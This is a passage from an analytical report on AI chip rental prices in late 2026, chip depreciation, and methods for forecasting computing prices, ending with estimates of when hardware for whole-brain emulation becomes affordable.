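| Multi-year contracts, some advanced chips | down 30–40% in a few weeks |
| SpaceX, small Blackwell clusters | from $15–15.50 to $10–12 |
| Featherless AI's new B200 and B300 leases, three to five years | 20% below October's average |
| B300 and GB300 contracts (SemiAnalysis) | down 10% in November |
| B300 (Ornn) | down 24% since mid-October |
| H200 (Ornn) | down 16% since early November |
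| B200 on demand (Ornn) | down 8.8%, 8–24 November |

Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53. Some AI startups also had more capacity than they needed, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

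Policy and finance contributed. New US rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which left more chips for the American market. Borrowing had become more expensive, and data-centre construction had been delayed. More supply was also expected. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027.

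Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, objected that average prices hid a split in the market. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk has a financial interest in this market because SpaceX rents out GPUs. His account can't be checked against the public indexes, which don't report large clusters separately.

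It is plausible, though. If developers lack buildings with power, uninstalled servers can pile up while clusters already running become more valuable. Musk told followers that SpaceX itself was looking to rent GB300s, but only ones already in operation.

Even after the falls, the B200 and H200 were renting for far more than in the spring. The investor Michael Burry predicted that, if the reports were true, the decline was only beginning, but a few weeks of data are too little to distinguish a correction from the start of a glut.

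A long decline would eventually affect NVIDIA. 财联社 cites a forecast by the bank Mizuho that a 4–13% cut in NVIDIA's prices could reduce its gross margin by 4–12 percentage points. The 12-point drop presumably also includes rising costs, because a 13% price cut alone would lower a 73% margin only to about 69%.

### How long a chip stays valuable

Companies that own AI chips deduct part of the purchase price from their profits each year. Many assume the chips will be useful for five or six years. Burry argued in November 2025 that this assumption inflates their reported profits, because NVIDIA replaces its products every two or three years.

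The useful life an owner assumes for a chip changes the reported profit but not the cash the chip brings in. For example, an H100 server share bought for $40,555 and rented at $2.74 an hour for 80% of the year, with running costs of 30 cents an hour, earns about $16,600 a year before depreciation and interest. Spreading the purchase price evenly over six years leaves an annual profit of about $9,800 before interest, while spreading it over three years leaves about $3,100.

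NVIDIA replies that older chips still earn rent. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA's Older GPUs Still Earn Rent* examines this argument for the neocloud CoreWeave. Some lenders have accepted a longer useful life for these chips. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's lenders use straight-line depreciation to zero over six years.

Rental prices in 2026 are strong evidence against a fixed three-year life for chips bought in 2022 or 2023. An H100 still rented for nearly $3 an hour four years after its launch, about the same as a contract in 2023. Asking prices for refurbished servers are also evidence of a longer life. Hashrate Index lists refurbished H100 servers at 76% of the price of new ones, whereas a six-year depreciation schedule would value a three-year-old server at 50% of its original price. But sellers may not get those prices, and the machines may vary in age.

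The critics' concern has more support in the earlier years. An H100 rented for 80% of the time from 2023 to 2025, at the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' contract rents, would have earned about $43,000 after running costs of 30 cents an hour. The chip and the rest of its server would have cost about $41,000, if the rest of the server added the same 36% as in AI Impacts' older example. After three years, the owner would have recovered the purchase price but little of the interest. Most of the profit depended on the period that followed, when there was a shortage.

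High rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what rents will be in a glut, and Blackwell chips cost more than H100s did, so their owners have more to lose. Chips also vary in how fast they physically decline. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* cites monitoring data in which the effective depreciation of identical GPUs differed by 30–45% between customers. Resale prices are of limited help because the loan agreements of the providers CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid them to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business.

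### What forward prices imply

A forward price is the price a buyer and seller agree on today for later delivery. The forward price of gold stays close to today's price plus the cost of storage and interest, because a trader can buy gold now and keep it. Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour, so the forward price of computing depends on the rent people expect, plus or minus a premium for taking the risk.

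Exchanges have tried to create a public market in such prices. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes plans for cash-settled futures on Ornn's index. The exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026), but a regulatory review delayed the listing, so long rental contracts are the better evidence for now.

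In April 2026, Silicon Data's estimates of future rents gave little sign that people expected rents to fall quickly. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the estimates showed that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay extra to secure chips. Between May and November, however, the B200's spot rent rose 28%, its 12-month contract rent 22% and its 24-month contract rent only 14%.

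Suppose the spot rent, the 12-month contract rent and the 24-month contract rent all began at 100 and rose to 128, 122 and 114. The 24-month rent is an average over two years, and the 12-month rent gives the first year's price, so the second year's price must be about 106 (2 × 114 − 122), or 17% below the spot rent. The 17% depends on the assumed equal start, but the 24-month rent fell 11% relative to the spot rent whatever the starting prices, so contract prices implied that part of the rise would be temporary.

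Traders call a market "backwardated" when prices for later delivery are below today's. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) measures how strong this effect had become by October in yearly revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity. The last column converts these figures to dollars per GPU-hour, assuming that each Blackwell GPU and its share of the equipment need two kilowatts.

| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Per GPU-hour |
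|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.10 |
| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.60 |
| 5 years (IREN, to NVIDIA) | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.20–4.30 |
| 5 years (Nscale, average) | $13.45 million | $3.10 |
| 5 years (IREN, to Microsoft) | $9.7 million | $2.20 |
| Construction cost spread over 5 years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.00–2.60 |

The short contracts brought in around four times the construction cost, while the cheapest five-year contract barely covered it. If the five-year rent of about $18.5 million were the average of expected rents that started at $40 million and fell at a constant rate, the expected fall would be about 40% a year. The true figure is probably smaller, because owners accept less for a long contract that gives them a secure income to borrow against, and some of these contracts may date from before the 2026 price rise. The same method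 gives a fall of more than 80% a year for the Microsoft contract, which is too extreme to be anyone's forecast.

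## Methods for forecasting computing prices and how they perform in tests

Rental contracts give some indication of computing prices a few years ahead, but forecasting prices for 2036 or 2046 requires extending a past trend, modeling its causes, or asking people who follow the industry. Researchers have tested the simplest of these methods on dozens of technologies and measured how large the errors usually are.

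### Extending the trend in time

The usual approach is to plot the logarithm of price against time, fit a straight line and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If prices have been 40% above the line for three years, the forecast for next year is still on the line, so it includes a sudden drop without any reason to expect one.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

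**log price next year = log price this year + drift + random shock**

The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of price, and the volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. Each forecast starts from the latest price, so an unexpected price change shifts the whole forecast path. On average, these forecasts were more accurate than those from the fitted line, especially over short horizons.

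The method needs only a series of past prices. It estimates the drift as the last log price minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, because the prices in between cancel out when the yearly changes are averaged. An unusual first or last year can therefore distort the forecast badly, as it would have for anyone who extended Epoch AI's spending-weighted series in mid-2024.

The random walk also contains no causes. It gives the same forecast whether chipmakers are about to double their research budgets or halve them.

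### Experience curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. An experience curve applies this rule to other products:

**unit cost = constant × (cumulative production)^ω**

The exponent ω is negative, and each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. For transistors ω is about −0.85, so each doubling cuts the cost by 44%.

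The common explanation for why costs fall as production grows is that manufacturers learn by doing. A growing market also attracts research spending, which can lower costs. Cheaper products sell in larger numbers, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production. The direction of cause and effect matters to a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by subsidising it, but less to a forecaster, provided that the relationship between cost and production holds.

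Forecasters have found it hard to tell whether production or time is the better predictor. If cost changes at a constant logarithmic rate μ and cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, then cost follows an experience curve with ω = μ ÷ r, even if production has no effect on cost. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. The table tests his formula with estimates from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

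| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | μ ÷ r | Fitted ω | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | −0.86 | −0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | −0.70 | −0.68 | 38% |
| Hard disks | 45% | 84% | −0.98 | −0.91 | 47% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | −0.38 | −0.38 | 23% |

The two middle columns of exponents nearly match, so the experience curve adds almost no information to the time trend for these products. Cumulative production grows smoothly even when annual production fluctuates, because each year adds only part of the total. Lafond and colleagues show that experience curves would forecast best if production growth fluctuated a lot, since forecasters could then measure how cost responds to production.

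The experience curve and the time trend give different forecasts once production growth changes permanently. If the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative transistor production halved, the experience curve would predict that costs fall by 22% a year, while the time trend would still predict 39%. The AI boom may eventually provide a test of the two methods. JPMorgan's estimates imply that AI chip shipments will grow by 61% in 2026 and 43% in 2027.

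A forecaster would first have to decide which production to count, though. AI chips share factories and techniques with phone processors, so NVIDIA's cumulative output is only part of the relevant experience. They would also have to forecast future production, which can be as hard as forecasting the price.

### Curves with a ceiling

Exponential growth in computing per dollar can't continue forever. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling L:

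**growth rate = k × (1 − current level ÷ L)**

Growth has slowed by only 1% from its initial rate k at 1% of the ceiling, and by 50% at half the ceiling. The data therefore contain little information about the ceiling until the slowdown is noticeable even without the curve.

Logistic curves that nearly match in the past can give very different forecasts. For example, two curves can both pass through today's price-performance and be growing at about 33% a year, even though one has a ceiling 100 times today's level and the other 10,000 times. Fifteen years ago these curves differed by 3%, but twenty years from now the first will have risen 75-fold and the second 273-fold. A 3% difference is too small to detect in real data, because chips on sale at the same time can differ threefold in performance per dollar, as NVIDIA's H20 and H100 did.

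In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried adding terms that would let the growth rate of GPU features change over time, but none fit the data appreciably better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. One of the curved versions implied that future GPUs would be slower than current ones. They went back to straight lines and added a physical limit.

In practice, the ceiling is an assumption, and forecasters should present it as one. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg used a curve with a ceiling to forecast hardware for brain emulation, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that prices would level off after falling about six orders of magnitude from their 2020 level. Readers can learn more from such a forecast by changing the ceiling than by checking how well the curve fits past prices.

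### Building a forecast from components

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's main method was to forecast the parts of a GPU and calculate its speed from them. They began with 21 features of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and kept two, the number of cores and the process size (the node name, such as 5 nm). The fitted equation was:

**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.0674 + 0.9186 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.3970 × log₁₀(process size in nm)**

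They then extended the trends in process size and number of cores until each hit a limit. Process size could shrink to somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nm. After that, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors per core, down to roughly 600,000, the lowest number in past GPUs. A thousand simulations with different limits and trends gave median dates of 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of all progress. The fastest GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32, excluding matrix units.

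Outside the matrix units, a GPU's peak speed is by definition twice its number of cores times its clock speed, so it is unsurprising that the equation explains 95% of the variation in speed. Forecasting the number of cores is harder, because time explains only 41% of its variation.

The H100 came out after the data ended, so we can use it to test the first half of the model. Given the chip's 16,896 cores and 5 nm process, the equation gives 47 teraFLOP/s. The actual figure is 67, so the prediction was 30% too low, which is reasonably good for a formula that ignores clock speed.

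It is too early to judge the forecast of a plateau, because the fastest FP32 chips have only just entered the range in which the model predicts progress will end. NVIDIA rates the FP32 performance of the B200's ordinary cores at about 75–80 teraFLOP/s, and that of the RTX PRO 6000, a server and workstation card from 2025, at about 120.

However, the forecast was for FP32 speed, which is the wrong measure for AI. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 but is barely faster at FP32, because NVIDIA used the extra transistors for matrix units. Its dense FP16 speed is 2,250 teraFLOP/s, more than twice the top of the forecast range. A component model can't include a component that designers haven't yet made important, and forecasters who use one can mistake a company's design choice for a physical limit.

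The limit on process size is also problematic because node names no longer describe a physical dimension. A manufacturer could sell a "0.5nm" chip without making any part of a transistor that small. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size is only a proxy, but argues that it has closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors.

The model also predicts that the median GPU would level off later than the fastest ones, at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and so end up faster than the best GPU, which is contradictory. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu trust the forecast for top GPUs more, but the contradiction shows how much the result depends on small differences between the fitted slopes.

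*Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts speed but not price. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, its authors explained that they had wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found price developments hard to estimate. The paper does give a limit of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use, but this figure seems to be an error. A chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² operations in total, which still has to be divided by the chip's price. At $10,000 a chip, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

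### Roadmaps, experts and tournaments

The semiconductor industry used to publish a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced it in 2016. Both list the dimensions, voltages and other properties that future chips will need, so that equipment makers and chipmakers can plan for the same dates. A roadmap is therefore partly a target, and the industry can make it come true by working towards it.

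The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) still made large errors. Its 2001 edition projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010, but the end of Dennard scaling kept them below 4 gigahertz. The engineers who wrote it knew far more about transistors than any outside forecaster, yet they extrapolated a trend that was about to end.

The 2022 IRDS expected the shrinking of chip dimensions to slow and stop around 2028, according to Epoch AI. Even if that proves right, it won't determine prices, which also depend on wafer costs, design and profit margins. Intel projected in 2022 that chips would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2030, but the projection can't be tested because it doesn't specify a number format. The H100 had nearly reached that speed in 2022 at FP16, but its ordinary FP32 cores were less than a tenth as fast.

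A more direct method is to survey forecasters about prices. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast the lowest price of one gigaFLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the median superforecaster's answers into 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2024, with prices halving every 4.1 years until 2050. At that rate, a dollar would buy 81 times as much computing in 2050 as in 2024. It would buy about 1,500 times as much if prices halved every 2.46 years, the trend Epoch AI measured for GPUs.

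By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already above the forecasters' 90% range for the end of 2024. One cause was that some forecasters had used outdated figures, so they predicted that the cheapest computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Others expected physical limits or a war over Taiwan to slow the decline in prices.

The miss is informative but hard to score precisely, because the question was about retail prices, and converting them to FLOP per dollar requires assumptions about service life and number format. An H100 provides from 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at FP32 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ at FP8, so the forecast of 7 × 10¹⁷ is too high at FP32 and too low at FP8.

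Simple methods did well in the tournament's wider results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat trend extension either. Many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such rules. Both groups underestimated the fast progress on AI benchmarks.

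### Backtests on dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made the largest comparison of forecasting formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology and each past year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data only, forecast costs for every later year, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

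| Rule | Unit cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright with a lag | cumulative production one year earlier | close to Wright |
| Moore | time | slightly behind Wright, mainly at long horizons |
| Goddard | annual production | worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | annual and cumulative production | worse at long horizons |
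| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | excluded after large, erratic errors |

"Moore" here means any exponential fall in cost at a constant rate. The Nordhaus rule fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is a sign of overfitting. Its equation includes both time and production, and because both follow smooth trends, the fit can't separate their effects, and small changes in the data change the estimates a lot.

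Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. For all the rules, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by roughly 0.025 with each additional year of forecast horizon, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and more than five for 2030.

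Wright's law also had an advantage in this test, because it was given the actual production in each future year, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Lafond and colleagues also used actual future production when they tested random-walk versions of both rules on 51 technologies, and again found the experience curve only slightly better. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Alberth (2008) had earlier found experience curves vastly superior, but measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years. Forecasts of the price in a given year are about as accurate when based on time alone, and they need less information.

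Farmer and Lafond tested how well their random walk model predicts the size of forecast errors. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Using six years of data for each forecast, they made all 6,391 possible forecasts up to 20 years ahead and compared the actual errors with the predicted ones.

### How fast the error grows

In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the error in log price is:

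**variance = K² × (h + h²/m)**

Here h is the horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over the horizon. The second comes from error in the estimated yearly drift, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the period the data cover. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source of error.

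In the backtest, actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. The reason is that surprises tend to continue. If prices fall unusually fast one year, they often do so the next year too. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ, the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next year's price change:

**variance = K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)**

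With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones across nearly all horizons. Forecasts also improved with longer records, so there was no sign that old data had become misleading. The pattern held for records of up to 35 yearly changes, although only five technologies had records that long.

The match is good evidence for the formula, with two reservations. Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit the same errors, although one number had to fit 20 horizons. They also kept only technologies that had improved over the whole period, which excluded cases such as nuclear power, whose cost rose. Even among the technologies they kept, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast. Over half of the 53 series are chemicals and only four are electronic hardware, so the test is better evidence about technology in general than about chips.

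### A worked forecast for GPUs

Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs cover the 15 years from 2006 to 2021, so m = 15. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a drift of ln 2 ÷ 2.46 = 0.282 a year, or 33% annual growth.

Epoch AI doesn't report the volatility of growth from year to year, but we can estimate it from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and fitted the line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly logarithmic improvement), where K is the volatility. For a yearly logarithmic improvement of 0.282, K is 0.234, so growth in a typical year falls between about 5% and 68%.

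Nordhaus's computing series provides a rough check on that line. His six growth rates for successive periods from 1945 to 2006 have a standard deviation of 0.19 in logarithmic units. The model predicts a standard deviation of 0.16 for ten-year averages, using the average drift over those years and a K from the same line. The estimate of K therefore looks about right for computing, or slightly low.

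For a forecast ten years ahead, the term h + h²/m is 10 + 100/15 = 16.7. Multiplying by 2.573 (the first bracket, for θ = 0.63) and subtracting 1.26 gives 41.6. Dividing by 1.397 and multiplying by K² gives a variance of 1.63, or a standard deviation of 1.28. The central forecast is e^(0.282 × 10), about 17 times the starting level. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, from the central forecast divided by 12.2 to the central forecast multiplied by 12.2.

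| Years ahead | Central forecast | Middle 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1-fold | 2.4 to 7.0 | 0.87 to 19 |
| 10 | 17-fold | 7.1 to 40 | 1.4 to 205 |
| 20 | 280-fold | 65 to 1,200 | 4.1 to 19,300 |

Computing that costs $1,000 at the start would cost about $60 ten years later, with a 95% interval of $5 to $730. A thousandfold improvement takes 24.5 years in the central forecast, and the chance of having reached it after 20 years is about 28%.

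These intervals are far wider than those usually reported with a trend. The 95% confidence interval for Epoch AI's doubling time is 2.24 to 2.72 years, which would imply a gain of between 164-fold and 487-fold over 20 years. But that interval reflects only the uncertainty in estimating the past trend from 470 GPUs, not the chance that the trend will change.

The next table shows how the ten-year forecast changes with the inputs. The second row uses the growth in FP16 speed per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's fastest data-centre chips.

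| Assumptions | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 17-fold | 1.4 to 205 |
| NVIDIA's fastest chips, 2007–2025 (drift 0.318, K = 0.262) | 24-fold | 1.6 to 364 |
| Volatility as low, relative to drift, as for transistors (K = 0.135) | 17-fold | 3.9 to 71 |
| No carry-over of shocks (θ = 0) | 17-fold | 2.6 to 109 |
| Only five yearly changes in the data (m = 5) | 17-fold | 0.64 to 440 |

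Volatility is the input most worth improving. Transistor prices were much less volatile than the fitted line predicts from the technology's rate of improvement, while DRAM prices were slightly more volatile than it predicts. If GPU prices behave like transistor prices, the base case considerably overstates the uncertainty.

Epoch AI's data ended five years ago. Growth of 31% a year, the rate between the H100 and the B200 at FP16, compounds to 3.9-fold over five years, and the 49% a year in Epoch AI's spending-weighted series compounds to 7.3-fold. Both are well inside the five-year interval, though neither measures the same FP32 quantity. This is a weak test, since almost any plausible result would have passed.

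### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the drift is unknown but constant. The drift can change, however, as it did when personal computers and cheap microprocessors spread after 1985. Some of the 53 technologies also had such changes, so θ already reflects changes of ordinary size, but not unusually large ones.

In Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar grew about 1,700-fold between 1985 and 1995, more than the formula's 95% intervals allow. Using the ten years of data before 1985, the formula forecasts ninefold growth, with an interval from no growth to 73-fold. Using all forty years since 1945, it forecasts 38-fold growth, with an interval from 2.4-fold to about 600-fold. Changes in Nordhaus's benchmarks may explain part of the jump, but it is hard to believe they explain most of it.

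A break toward slower progress is at least as plausible now. The formula treats faster and slower progress as equally likely on a logarithmic scale and sets no upper limit on gains. The top of its 20-year interval is a 19,300-fold gain, well above the roughly 2,200-fold that energy limits would allow for conventional chips at a constant electricity price. Accepting that limit means cutting off the top of the interval and lowering the probability of the largest gains, which makes the distribution lopsided. The central forecast of a 280-fold gain is still possible, but on a logarithmic scale it would use up much of the improvement the limit allows.

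The intervals also describe growth from a known starting point, so turning them into a price requires today's FLOP per dollar. For a single chip, that figure varies elevenfold across reasonable assumptions about number format, utilisation and service life. Over five years, this variation can matter more than uncertainty about the trend. Forecasters can remove most of it by specifying the chip, the number format and the kind of price in advance. Neither Intel's projection nor the tournament's question fully specified these.

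## When hardware for a brain emulation becomes affordable

The best-known estimates of how much computing a whole-brain emulation needs come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford. The roadmap distinguishes an emulation, which has to reproduce both a brain's outward behaviour and the internal processes that cause it, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour.

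### How much computing each level of detail needs

Nobody knows how much detail of the brain a model has to copy. The roadmap assumes that at some level of detail, simple rules can replace everything smaller. For example, a rule for how a synapse (a connection between two neurons) changes a signal might replace the chemistry inside it. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible.

The roadmap lists eleven possible levels and estimates the computing needed to run most of them in real time:

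**FLOP/s = number of parts × FLOP per update × updates per second**

An electrophysiological model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments. At 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates a second, it needs 10²² FLOP/s.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neural populations | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | when each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
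| 5. Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels in each compartment | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| 7. Proteome | also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
| 10. Single molecules | the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Most workshop participants expected brain emulation to require a level of detail between 4 and 6, a range over which the required FLOP/s vary by a factor of ten million. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

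The roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a spiking network may be ten times too low. The roadmap lists 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, and it doesn't explain the difference. We use 10¹⁸ below, but the higher figure would delay every date for this level by one decade time.

A project could also accept a slower emulation. The roadmap lists a 2005 simulation of 10¹¹ very simple neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses that ran on 27 processors and took about 49 days to simulate each second of brain time.

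### The roadmap's dates for a $1 million machine

Sandberg and Bostrom used two price trends. For commodity computers, they found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. FLOP/s grew more slowly, roughly as the 0.88th power of instructions per second, so the decade time for FLOP/s was 5.6 ÷ 0.88, or about 6.4 years. For supercomputers, they used a decade time of 3.7 years. In 2007 dollars, the formulas are:

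**commodity: FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 million × 10^((year − 2007) ÷ 6.36)**

**supercomputer: FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 million × 10^((year − 2008) ÷ 3.7)**

For a machine with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to cost $1 million, hardware must provide 10¹² FLOP/s per dollar. The commodity formula reaches that level around 2043, close to the roadmap's date of 2042. The supercomputer formula reaches it in 2026, but the roadmap gives 2019.

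The roadmap's supercomputer dates match the formula only for a budget of $100 million, the approximate price of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer in 2008. The roadmap also says to subtract 11.1 years for a $1 billion project, which would put a 10¹⁸ FLOP/s machine in 2008. At Roadrunner's price, $1 billion would have bought only about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s that year, which is further evidence that the dates assume a $100 million budget. The table therefore includes corrected dates for $1 million.

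| Level | Commodity | Supercomputer, as printed | Supercomputer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network (10¹⁸) | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrophysiology (10²²) | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolome (10²⁵) | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

### How the two price trends turned out

For 2025, the formulas predict 1.6 billion FLOP/s per 2007 dollar for commodity computers and about 400 billion for supercomputers. US consumer prices rose by roughly 55% between 2007 and 2025, so a $40,000 chip costs about $25,800 in 2007 dollars. The next table compares the forecasts with chips at their peak dense speeds. It uses the 2025 price of $26,000 for the H100 and Zheng and colleagues' price of $40,000 for the B200.

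| Chip and format | Billion FLOP/s per 2007 dollar | Multiple of commodity forecast | Multiple of supercomputer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP32 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| H100, FP16 | 59 | 38 | 0.15 |
| B200, FP16 | 87 | 56 | 0.22 |
| B200, FP8 | 174 | 111 | 0.43 |
| B200, FP4 | 349 | 222 | 0.87 |

The supercomputer forecast was too optimistic even for the shortest number format, and it was further off when tested on a supercomputer. The American machine El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, and such machines typically cost about $600 million, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. That is about 4.4 billion FLOP/s per 2007 dollar, or one-fiftieth of the formula's value for 2024. Roadrunner and El Capitan were both measured on the same FP64 benchmark, so number formats don't explain the gap.

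Much of the formula's error comes from its decade time (the time for a tenfold increase) of 3.7 years, which was based on a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The list recorded their speed but not their price, and supercomputers were becoming faster partly because governments were buying bigger ones. From Roadrunner to El Capitan, speed per dollar grew tenfold about every six years, close to the rate for commodity hardware.

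The commodity forecast was more accurate. It was 2.5 times too low for the H100 at FP32 and four times too low for El Capitan, which is a small error after 17 or 18 years. It didn't account for the gains from matrix units and shorter number formats, because its data came mainly from general-purpose computers. A footnote in the roadmap mentions a debate over whether consumer GPUs already cost about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s in 2008, a price the commodity formula doesn't reach until 2028.

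### When 10¹⁸ FLOP/s will cost $1 million

A machine with a peak of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs 444 B200s, each of which performs 2,250 trillion FP16 FLOP/s and costs $40,000, for a total of about $18 million. The price has to fall 18-fold to meet the roadmap's budget of $1 million. If FP16 speed per dollar grows by 31% a year, as it did from the H100 to the B200, that will take until about 2036. At 43% a year, the rate Zheng and colleagues found, it will take until 2033. Adjusting the budget for inflation would bring either date forward by one or two years.

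These dates assume that the emulation can use the full FP16 speed of the chip's matrix units. But a firing neuron sends small updates to thousands of other neurons scattered across memory, which is a poor match for matrix multiplication.

The largest recent brain simulation ran at 1.1% of its hardware's peak speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, while the nodes have a combined FP64 peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

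| Assumption | Cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2025 | $1 million at 31% a year | $1 million at 43% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, full peak | $4.4 million | 2031 | 2029 |
| FP16, full peak | $18 million | 2036 | 2033 |
| FP16, with 36% extra for the server | $24 million | 2037 | 2034 |
| FP32 on the B200's ordinary cores, full peak | about $520 million | 2048 | 2043 |
| FP16, 1% utilisation | $1.8 billion | 2053 | 2046 |

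The FP4 row is the least realistic, because a neuron's voltage changes by a tiny amount at each step and a format with only 16 values would round most of those changes away. The last row is a rough guide, since different chips and software could achieve more or less than 1%. But a date in the early 2030s is hard to defend without explaining how the simulation would keep the matrix units busy.

Hardware for more detailed emulations would become affordable much later. Enough B200s to provide 10²² FLOP/s would cost $178 billion today, assuming they run at full FP16 peak. The price would fall to $1 billion between 2040 and 2044, and to $1 million between 2059 and 2070. For a metabolome model, it would reach $1 million between 2078 and 2095.

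Electricity would become the main expense long before then. Even at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, 10²² FP16 FLOP/s would draw about 34 megawatts. That electricity would cost $30 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so a $1 million machine would do little to make the emulation affordable.

### Memory and communication

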